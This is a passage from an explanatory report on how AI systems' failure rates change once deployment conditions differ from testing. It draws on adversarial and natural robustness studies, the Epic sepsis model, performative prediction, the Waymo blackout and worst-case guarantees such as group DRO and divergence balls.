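Accuracy on the old test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for the standard models. Resistance to artificial damage added little. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none, and the correlation for resistance to attacks was −0.05. These correlations are too low for an attack score to substitute for a test on new photographs. A modest link is still possible, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied by only a few percentage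 points between models, and random error in such small differences weakens any correlation.

More training data was the only remedy that helped across several natural shifts, and its effects were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, the largest gain was 2.1 points of effective robustness, from a network trained on 11,000 image classes. Another network, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than its accuracy on the original test set predicted. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller for current systems.

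Adversarial training did help with one kind of natural shift. Taori and colleagues took frames from videos and scored each model on the worst frame among about 20 neighbours that all look nearly the same to a person. Adversarially trained models beat the prediction by 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But their overall accuracy was much lower, so among networks of one common design they still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below the versions without adversarial training, on average. The video test resembles an attack because the changes are small and the score depends on the worst of them.

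A clearer success came on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one network that combined adversarial training with a modified design gained 5.7 points over its starting model. So adversarial training sometimes helps with a large natural change, but Taori and colleagues found no general rule for when it does.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and also reported a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. Pretraining on more data or on unlabelled data improved natural robustness.

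*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proposes a mechanism by which adversarial training can make a classifier less robust to natural shift. In a collection of images where water birds nearly always appear over water, a classifier can use the bird's shape, which is reliable, or the background, which fails when a duck is on a lawn. An attacker who may change every input value by a small fixed amount can easily obscure a clue whose values differ little between classes, but not one whose values differ a lot. If the background differs more between classes than the shape does, adversarial training pushes the classifier towards the background, and it then does worse on water birds pictured on lawns.

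The effect can also be the opposite. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied this kind of attack in a simple model with one reliable clue and one misleading one. When the misleading clue matched the right answer only moderately often in training, attacks on the training data usually made the classifier rely on it less. When it matched nearly always, attacks could help if the reliable clue was easier to learn, but did harm if the misleading clue was easier. The experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data, so they show how both results can arise but can't be used to predict which one will occur with a particular camera.

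### Attacks under shifted conditions

Natural shift and deliberate attack can also occur together, as when someone attacks a system in fog. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether protection against attacks survives a change of conditions. They collected 706 models built to resist attacks and attacked them on ordinary pictures, on pictures from other collections, and on pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage. They also tried six attacks the models had not been trained against.

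Accuracy under attack was on average 18 percentage points lower on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures than on ordinary ones for one type of attack, and 20 points lower for another. On ImageNet it was 27 points lower. The best-protected CIFAR-10 network got 71% of ordinary pictures right under attack, but only 44% of shifted ones. Fog lowered accuracy under attack by an average of 30 points. Gaussian noise lowered it by an average of only 9 points, but by 46 for one training method.

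Models that were more robust to attacks on ordinary pictures were usually more robust on shifted ones too. For the natural CIFAR-10 shifts, a straight line fitted the results almost exactly, and each 10-point gain in robustness on ordinary pictures came with a gain of about 6.4 points on shifted ones. For ImageNet pictures in fog, the same gain came with about 1 point. Li and colleagues extended such lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on ordinary pictures. Its robustness on shifted pictures would be only 66% or 71% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and 43% on ImageNet. No existing model is close to perfect, so these limits depend on the lines staying straight well beyond the data. A new training method could also break the trend.

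The benchmark included two networks trained to handle damaged pictures rather than attacks. The better one handled shift well but had almost no protection against attacks. With no attacker, it got 84% of shifted pictures right, compared with 76% for the best-protected network. Under attack, it got 1% of ordinary pictures right.

### Severity and remedies

No shift can cause a higher failure rate than an adversary who can submit any input, because that adversary always succeeds if the failure set contains an input they can use. But a shift can make failures rarer than they were in testing, as it did for the road camera in the desert, so the average case is not a lower limit. The worst case is not an upper limit either if it means the worst small change to each test picture, which is what most of these experiments measured.

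For example, two imaginary cameras each fail 1% of the time in testing. Camera X misreads 1% of the noisy versions of every scene. Camera Y misreads every version of a foggy scene and no version of any other, and 1% of the test scenes are foggy. An attacker who can only add a little noise can defeat camera X on every scene but camera Y on only 1 scene in 100, so camera Y looks safer at every point on the q-norm scale above q = 1. But on a coastal road where 1 scene in 5 is foggy, camera X still fails 1% of the time, while camera Y fails 20% of the time, which is 20 times both its average and its worst-case failure rate under noise.

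The scale misses this because it reweights the changes to each picture, while moving to the coast changes which pictures arrive. Researchers could widen the set of changes to include natural variation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for training against variation in lighting, weather and camera defects, which can be large. A q-norm over amounts of fog would at least cover the right hazard, if researchers could estimate how common each amount is.

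The ranking of models can also depend on the type of shift and its strength. *CNS-Bench* (2025) increased the strength of changes such as snow and artistic style step by step. With a painting style, a vision transformer did better than the other models at low strength but worse at high strength. With a cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but many occurred at one particular strength of the cartoon style. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees of Distribution Shifts* (2023) likewise found that one model's lead over another can disappear when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger.

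Placing natural shift between the average and the worst case therefore gives a rough idea of its severity but is little help in choosing a remedy. Whether a remedy carries over seems to depend more on how closely the new changes resemble those in training than on how harmful they are. Adversarial training helps with noise and small differences between video frames, but it often worsens performance in fog. The coastal town can learn more from a few hundred foggy photographs than from either camera's score under attack.

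## How ordinary use concentrates failures

The coastal town's camera failed more often because of where the town installed it. With many AI systems, users also decide case by case what to submit, and then act on the answers. Those decisions can make inputs from a system's failure set more common, even if nobody knows which inputs are in that set. Slow changes in the world can do the same, and so can a sudden event that affects every copy of a system at once.

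### Handing over the hard cases

People tend to consult a tool about the cases they can't settle themselves. Suppose an insurer buys software to check claims. It fails on half of the hard claims and on 1 in 10,000 easy ones. Hard claims make up 0.1% of the tests, so the tested failure rate is about 0.06%:

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006

In use, the staff settle most of the easy claims on their own, and hard claims make up 5% of what the software receives. Its failure rate is now about 2.5%:

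0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.025

The failure rate has risen about 42-fold, although neither the software nor the right answer to any claim has changed. The rise is smaller than the likelihood ratio of 50 for hard claims because about a sixth of the failures in testing came from easy claims, which are slightly less common in use.

Ordinary behaviour would produce this mix. If hard claims are 0.1% of everything the insurer receives, the staff would produce it by handing over every hard claim and 1 in 53 easy ones. Out of a million claims received, the software would make about 502 mistakes, compared with about 600 if the staff had handed over everything. Selection slightly reduces the number of mistakes but makes each answer much less trustworthy. Someone who has read the test report expects about 1 wrong answer in 1,700 and gets 1 in 40. The software may still be worth having if the staff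 would have got most of the hard claims wrong, provided they know how often its answers are likely to be wrong.

Better performance on easy claims would hardly reduce failures in use. If the software never failed on an easy claim, its failure rate in testing would drop by a sixth, but its failure rate in use would stay at about 2.5%. Even then, to reach one failure in a million in use, it could fail on no more than 1 in 50,000 hard claims.

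This assumes that software fails more often on the cases people find hard. If its failures were unrelated to human difficulty, the staff's choices would leave the failure rate at 0.06%. Li and colleagues found some overlap for photographs, where networks did worse on the pictures that people also got wrong.

Researchers have measured a related problem in hospitals. Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, sells the sepsis model that the University of Michigan switched off in 2020. The model repeatedly scores each patient's risk, and a high score is most useful before the staff have noticed the sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked the model's scores on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They first counted every prediction, then only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis,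 and finally only those also made before the staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics.

Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
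|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the staff had also ordered a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, close to the 4.9% rate among all patients, so staff would have learned almost nothing from an alert at that stage. The early predictions used less data, which may explain part of the decline. But the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy probably came from doctors who had already acted. These patients were the ones for whom a warning could have made a difference, and nobody had selected them to be hard for the model.

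### Drift away from the records

A model learns from past records, and the world keeps changing after the records end, sometimes too slowly for anyone to notice from month to month. Suppose the share of hard claims reaching the insurer's software starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. With 10,000 claims a month, the software makes about 6 mistakes a month at the start and 11 a year later, a difference that could easily be chance. After five years it makes about 160 a month. The records a system consults can also go out of date. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) reports that a targeting database still listed an Iranian school as a military facility when an American missile hit it.

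Epic developed its sepsis model from records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, as reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

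At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 1 in 8 flagged patients had sepsis. Of the 843 cases the model caught, doctors had given antibiotics in time anyway in 660, but not in the other 183.

Drift may account for some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but the two evaluations also used different hospitals and different definitions of sepsis. Epic's definition relied on billing codes. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A model can therefore do worse in use because its buyer defines the correct answer differently, even if the patients are exactly like those in the tests.

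The patients probably mattered too. The meta-analysis of later studies found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once and where sepsis was more common, so there were more cases to catch. Santoro attributes the failure at Michigan to incomplete and badly coded records. Researchers who have tested the model name other possible causes, including its use of antibiotics as an input, its definition of sepsis and its limited ability to work in new places.

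Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, whereas the original added up weighted risk factors. Each hospital can adjust the new version to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with between 0.65 and 0.84 for the original at the same sites. Epic told them that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

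The new version still raises many false alarms. When the threshold was low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or get far more alerts than it expected. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

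Local adjustment deals with differences between hospitals, but each hospital adjusts the model to its past patients. The four-site study began collecting data as soon as each site switched versions and reports only one overall figure per site, covering 2 to 18 months, so it provides little evidence about how long the benefit lasts.

### Feedback from the system's own answers

Sepsis alerts affect treatment in a hospital, whereas the camera does not affect the weather on the coastal road. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the Epic Sepsis Predictive Model in 2 County Emergency Departments*, note that an alert may lead staff to order antibiotics and cultures, and that these orders may then change the model's score.

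The orders can also change what later counts as the right answer. In the four-site study, patients counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ damage and had received antibiotics and a culture. A mistaken alert could therefore prompt orders that made it look correct. If an alert instead leads to treatment that stops an infection early, a useful warning can look like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their past levels after the switch to the new version, which suggests that the switch had little effect. But these hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison could not detect any feedback those alerts had caused.

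Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. Their name for it covers any prediction that changes the thing it predicts. Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution of data. They replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results once people are using a model with settings θ. The loss that matters, which they call the performative risk, is then:

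PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Suppose a road has a 30-minute delay every evening until an app starts to forecast it. For each minute of delay in the forecast, enough drivers take another route to shorten the real delay by half a minute. The app, trained on old records, forecasts 30 minutes, so the delay drops to 15. The forecast matches the records exactly but is 15 minutes too high once drivers act on it.

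The makers can retrain the app on the new data. It then forecasts 15 minutes, fewer drivers leave the road, and the delay rises to 22.5. The next forecast is 22.5, and the delay falls to 18.75. After several more rounds, the forecast and the delay settle at 20 minutes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data that its own use produces.

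Retraining does not always get there. If each forecast minute shortened the delay by 1.2 minutes, a forecast of 30 would empty the road, the next forecast would be zero, and all the drivers would come back. The forecasts would alternate between 30 and 0 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For a forecast judged by its squared error, γ/β is 1, so the theorem guarantees that retraining leads to a stable model when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, because a different model might have led people to behave more predictably.

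Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who changed their details to suit a credit-scoring model. Retraining converged when the applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. Under the response test, strategic users like these belong with adversaries, because they change what they submit when the model's mistakes change. The drivers do not, because they react to the forecast whether it is right or wrong and gain nothing from its errors.

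For both groups, the failure rate under D(θ) is a definite number once people have adjusted to the model, but it applies only to that version of the model. A better forecast may well lower the rate for the drivers, but a lender that measures a 2% failure rate this year can't assume that next year's model will do as well.

### One event, every copy

Selection, drift and feedback can each raise the average failure rate while the failures stay scattered over the year. But some events put every copy of a system into the same unusual condition at the same time. The Covid-19 pandemic did this to the sepsis model, and total alerts rose across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied. A hospital could not easily borrow nurses to check the alerts, because other hospitals were under the same strain.

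Waymo's robotaxi fleet in San Francisco had a much faster version of this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

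Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, that its cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

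The figure of 1,593 counts stops, and Waymo points out that these include stops for traffic jams, other drivers' behaviour and routine road conditions, not only failures at dark signals. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, but the figure is not a count of cars.

A queue can turn a manageable number of requests into a standstill. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, and ten remote workers can together answer 600 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every four hours, so the workers get 200 requests an hour and the cars rarely wait long. If a small power cut affects 100 cars, and each of those asks for help twice per hour of driving, the total rises to 375 requests an hour, which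 the workers can still handle.

If the power cut affects all 800 cars, they at first send 1,600 requests an hour. The queue grows until 500 cars are standing still and the other 300 send only 600 requests an hour. Each stopped car then waits about 50 minutes for an answer. Smaller outages produce fewer requests, which may be why the same procedure had, in Waymo's words, been "effective during smaller outages". Even a thousand tests of one car at a dark signal, on different days, would not have revealed the problem.

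### The same total in one hour

A yearly failure rate doesn't show how many failures happen together. Suppose each of 800 cars in a city stalls for one hour a year. If the cars stall independently, the city has about two stalled cars a day, and five or more would stall in the same hour about once in 2,000 years. If a yearly power cut causes all the stalls, the city has none for 364 days and then 800 in one hour. The average is the same in both cases, but a tow truck and a traffic officer can handle two stalled cars a day, whereas 800 at once can block the tow trucks too.

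The event that causes the failures may also increase the harm from each one. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that emergency calls were about 40% above average on the day of the power cut, and calls to the fire department were up 58%. During this surge, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

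The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. One stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another car before more crews could get in. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire.

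Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, speaking at a hearing in January. Only three cases are documented, but the city believes its records are incomplete because staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city found at least four such incidents. The city concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. The evidence shows that clustering caused serious delays, but it isn't sufficient to calculate the total harm.

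Waymo called the combination of circumstances "a novel challenge". The city replied that power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters will certainly happen, however a company describes them, and asked the regulator to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake.

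Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. Both measures should help in the next power cut, but they may do less in an earthquake, when the requests could be about blocked roads. Hiring remote workers in proportion to the fleet would not be enough either. In the invented example, doubling both the cars and the workers would still leave cars waiting 50 minutes for an answer, but with 1,000 cars stopped in the same streets.

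## Worst-case guarantees over subpopulations and nearby distributions

Buyers seldom know the new mix of conditions as precisely as the coastal town example assumed. A worst-case guarantee bounds the failure probability for every mix of a stated kind, so a buyer only needs evidence that the real mix will be of that kind.

The simplest guarantees follow from the tested failure rate by arithmetic and require no knowledge of how the system works, but they allow a rare failure to become hundreds or thousands of times as common. Guarantees that use named groups or chosen attributes can be much tighter, but someone has to choose those groups or attributes well.

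### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

Choose a share α, such as 1%, and consider every subpopulation that makes up at least that share of the tested distribution. A subpopulation can be any part of the mix, even one that nobody has a name for. Formally, Q is a subpopulation of P with share a if P consists of Q and some remainder R:

P = aQ + (1 − a)R, where a ≥ α

Let p be the probability of failure under P. The failures in Q are some of the failures in P, so a × Q(A) cannot exceed p. The same reasoning applies to any set of inputs, so no input can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in the tests. In other words, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/α. As no probability can exceed 1, this gives:

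worst case = the smaller of 1 and p/α

Some subpopulation always reaches this limit. It contains all of the system's failures and enough correct answers to bring its share of the population up to α. If p is 1 in 10,000 and α is 1%, the system fails on 1 in 100 of its cases.

The converse also holds, so any mix with no likelihood ratio above 1/α is a subpopulation that makes up at least α of the test mix. On the coastal road, foggy dusk scenes are 200 times as common as in the tests, and all other scenes are slightly less common. The road's whole mix is therefore a subpopulation with a share of 1/200, even though four-fifths of its scenes are not foggy. If the camera fails in 1 in 10,000 test scenes, its failure rate on the road can be at most 200 times as high, or 1 in 50. The camera reaches this limit because all its failures happen in fog.

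For the insurer's software, hard claims became 50 times as common, so α is 2%. The limit is 3%, slightly above the actual failure rate of about 2.5%.

Some mistakes are worse than others, so testers often record a loss for each case instead of only a success or failure. The worst-case loss is then the average over the fraction α of cases with the highest losses. Investors use the same measure for financial losses and call it conditional value at risk.

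### Training for the worst named group

The worst subpopulation may have no counterpart in the real world. A camera's worst 1% consists of every scene it misread plus enough others to make up the 1%, and no real road has that mix of scenes. A buyer who can name the conditions that might become more common can often get a more realistic worst-case limit.

If the tested distribution consists of named groups, the deployment distribution may contain them in any proportions. As long as conditions within each group stay the same, the overall failure rate is a weighted average of the groups' failure rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the road camera's groups are "fog at dusk" and "everything else", the worst-case failure rate is 1 in 10, no matter how often the town has fog at dusk. This limit does not depend on α, because even the smallest group may make up the entire deployment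 distribution.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a small group contributes little to that average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead trained networks to minimise the highest loss of any group, a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each training example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the network gets better at them. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped.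 The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not cover their experiments.

They tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually agreed with the right answer. The first was to tell water birds from land birds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land. The second was to tell whether a celebrity's hair was blond or dark, and only 1,387 of 162,770 photographs showed blond men. The third was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Words such as "never" were common in the contradictions, so a network could learn to rely on them.

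At first, group DRO did little on two of the tasks. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so ordinary training had already reduced every group's loss nearly to zero, leaving almost nothing to improve. On new photographs of celebrities, both methods got 41.1% of the worst group right. Group DRO did help with the birds, raising accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%. Both methods averaged about 97% on the birds overall.

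Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty for large weights, so the networks had to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. With the strong penalty, networks trained the ordinary way classified only 21.3% of the worst bird group correctly, compared with 84.6% for networks trained with group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy after further tuning, with average accuracy in brackets.

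| Task | Ordinary training | Each group sampled equally often | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

For the photographs, most of the improvement came from showing the network each group equally often. That did not work for the sentence pairs, apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rarest group. Group DRO can adjust the emphasis during training based on each group's loss rather than its size.

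These are large improvements, but 91.4% accuracy still means about 1 failure in 12. The guarantee also depends on conditions within each group staying the same. If the fog in the tests was thin and the coastal fog is thick, the camera may misread more than 1 foggy scene in 10. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can still work when the groups are imperfectly specified, but a mixture of known groups can't represent a condition absent from all of them.

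### Finding the worst subpopulation from attributes

A system can do reasonably well on each group and badly where groups overlap. Warfarin is a common blood thinner, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) found that a dosing model's errors varied much more across age and race together than across either alone. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten attributes with five values each have nearly 10 million combinations.

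In this method, the tester chooses some attributes, Z, and a minimum share, α. The method covers every subpopulation of at least that size that differs from the tested distribution only in how common each value of Z is. If μ(Z) is the average loss among cases with the same value of Z, the worst-case loss is the average of μ(Z) over the share α of cases where it is highest.

The worst case can depend heavily on the choice of attributes. Cameras X and Y both fail 1% of the time in testing, camera X evenly across all scenes and camera Y on every foggy scene and no others. If α is 5% and the only attribute is the weather, the worst case is 1% for camera X and 20% for camera Y. If Z instead describes every detail of the picture, the worst case is 20% for both, because a subpopulation can then include all of camera X's scattered failures.

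A test shows the loss for each patient but not the average loss for all patients with the same attributes, so Li and colleagues estimate the worst case in two stages. They first use part of the test data to train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. They then apply this model to the remaining cases and select the fraction α with the highest predicted losses.

The average of those predictions would include any errors the second model makes, so Li and colleagues correct it by the average difference between the real and predicted losses of the selected cases. Suppose 2,000 cases remain and α is 5%, so the model selects 100. If their predicted average loss is 0.30 but their real average loss is 0.24, the corrected estimate is 0.24. They then swap the parts of the data, so that every case is used in both stages, and average the results.

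They proved that, under certain conditions, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n cases, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. But if the second model misses a pattern, the cases it selects will not be the worst ones, and the estimate will tend to be too low. The bounds that Li and colleagues give for a fixed amount of data include a term for a second model too simple to represent the true pattern, which is hard to calculate in practice because nobody observes the true pattern.

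For warfarin, they compared four dosing models on data from 4,788 patients. They suggested an α of 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. In the worst 5%, the loss was as much as six times the average. The general limit of 1/α would have allowed 20 times, so the estimate gives a doctor considerably more information. The simplest model, a linear regression, did about as well as the others even in the worst 5%, so there was little reason to use a more complex one.

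A second experiment tested whether the estimate could help choose a model for future conditions. Four image classifiers identified land use in satellite photographs, and each got about 60% right on photographs from 2013 or earlier. A version of DenseNet had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT, a classifier adapted from CLIP, did much better on the estimated worst subpopulations.

On photographs from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate at 56%, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, where all four models did worst, it got 38% right and the others got 31% to 33%. The estimate therefore identified the best model without using any later photographs. This is only one comparison of four models, though, and Li and colleagues included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had found it robust.

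A tester with no particular α in mind can set the highest acceptable loss and look for the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. Li and colleagues call this value a certificate of robustness. If it is 30%, the system performs acceptably on every subpopulation that makes up more than 30% of its users, but it may perform unacceptably on a group that makes up a quarter of them.

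### Event inflation

A guarantee can also cover every mix within a stated distance of the tested one. This set of mixes is called a ball, and the distance is its radius. Duchi and Namkoong use distances computed by averaging a penalty on the likelihood ratio, L, over the tested distribution. For the chi-square distance, the penalty is (L − 1)²/2, so the distance is half the variance of L.

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study "event inflation", the largest probability that an event such as a failure can reach within a ball. For any mix in the ball, replacing each failure's likelihood ratio with the average over all failures, and doing the same for correct answers, keeps the total probability of failure the same. It also can't increase the distance, because averaging never raises a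 convex penalty. To find the event inflation, it is therefore enough to consider mixes that make every failure more common by one factor and every correct answer less common by another.

If the failure probability rises from p to q, those factors are q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p). The chi-square distance is then:

(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

Setting this equal to the radius ρ and solving for q gives:

worst case = p + √(2ρp(1 − p))

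This formula holds until p reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ), where the worst case becomes 1. When failures are rare, the square root is by far the larger term. With ρ = 0.5 and a tested failure rate of one in a million, the square root term is about 1 in 1,000.

The Kullback-Leibler distance, which comes from information theory, has a penalty that grows more slowly for large likelihood ratios. Its worst case is the value of q above p that satisfies:

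q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, so the worst-case failure rate within a given radius is p plus that radius. The table compares these limits for a failure with a tested rate of one in a million. The last column gives the tested rate that would keep the worst case at one in a million.

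| Permitted shift | Worst case | Tested rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any subpopulation of at least 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Chi-square radius of 0.5 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a trillion |
| Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.01 | About 1.6 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10^4349 |
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | About 1 in 100 | No rate is low enough |

The table does not show which distance is strictest in general, because its rows permit different amounts of shift. But a low tested failure rate may guarantee little once the distribution shifts. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million at a chi-square radius of 0.5, a developer needs a tested rate of about one in a trillion, which would take trillions of test cases to check directly.

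The Kullback-Leibler row is so extreme because this distance increases very little when very rare events become more common. Making a one-in-a-million failure 1,000 times as common produces a chi-square distance of about 0.5 but a Kullback-Leibler distance of only 0.006. If the developer lowered the tested failure rate from one in a million to one in a trillion, the worst case in the chi-square row would fall by a factor of 1,000. In the Kullback-Leibler row, it would fall only from about 1.6 in 1,000 to 0.5 in 1,000.

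Aigner-Horev and colleagues study a family of distances indexed by a number k greater than 1. For a fixed radius and rare failures, the worst case shrinks in proportion to p^(1 − 1/k). The chi-square distance has k = 2, which gives the square root. Higher values of k bring the worst case closer to being proportional to p, and Duchi and Namkoong note that the limit, k = ∞, corresponds to conditional value at risk. The subpopulation guarantee and the chi-square ball therefore belong to the same family. The Kullback-Leibler distance is the limit as k approaches 1.

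### When robust training changes nothing

The worst-case failure probability within any of these balls depends on the system only through p, and it rises with p until it reaches 1. A developer who minimises the error rate in testing therefore also minimises the worst-case rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for the general class of distances that average a convex penalty on the likelihood ratio.

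The result concerns 0–1 loss, which counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0. Developers usually train classifiers with a smoother loss, which also depends on the classifier's confidence. With a smoother loss, the robust method can produce a different classifier, but not necessarily a more robust one. Hu and colleagues showed that, for classifiers that choose between two answers, the method amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. They argued that this does more harm than good because it gives more influence to outliers such as mislabelled examples.

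Part of the problem is that a ball allows individual examples to be reweighted whether or not they have anything in common. At a chi-square radius of 0.5, cameras X and Y both have a worst case of about 11%, which doesn't help a buyer choose between them for a foggy road. If the buyer specifies fog as a group, the worst cases are 1% for camera X and 100% for camera Y. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend adding assumptions about the structure of the shift.

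Robust training is more useful when the size of an error matters. Duchi and Namkoong showed that guarding against all distributions in a ball around the tested one is equivalent to controlling the largest losses under the tested distribution. In their experiments, training this way often reduced losses on difficult subpopulations but made average performance moderately worse.

### Conditions missing from the tests

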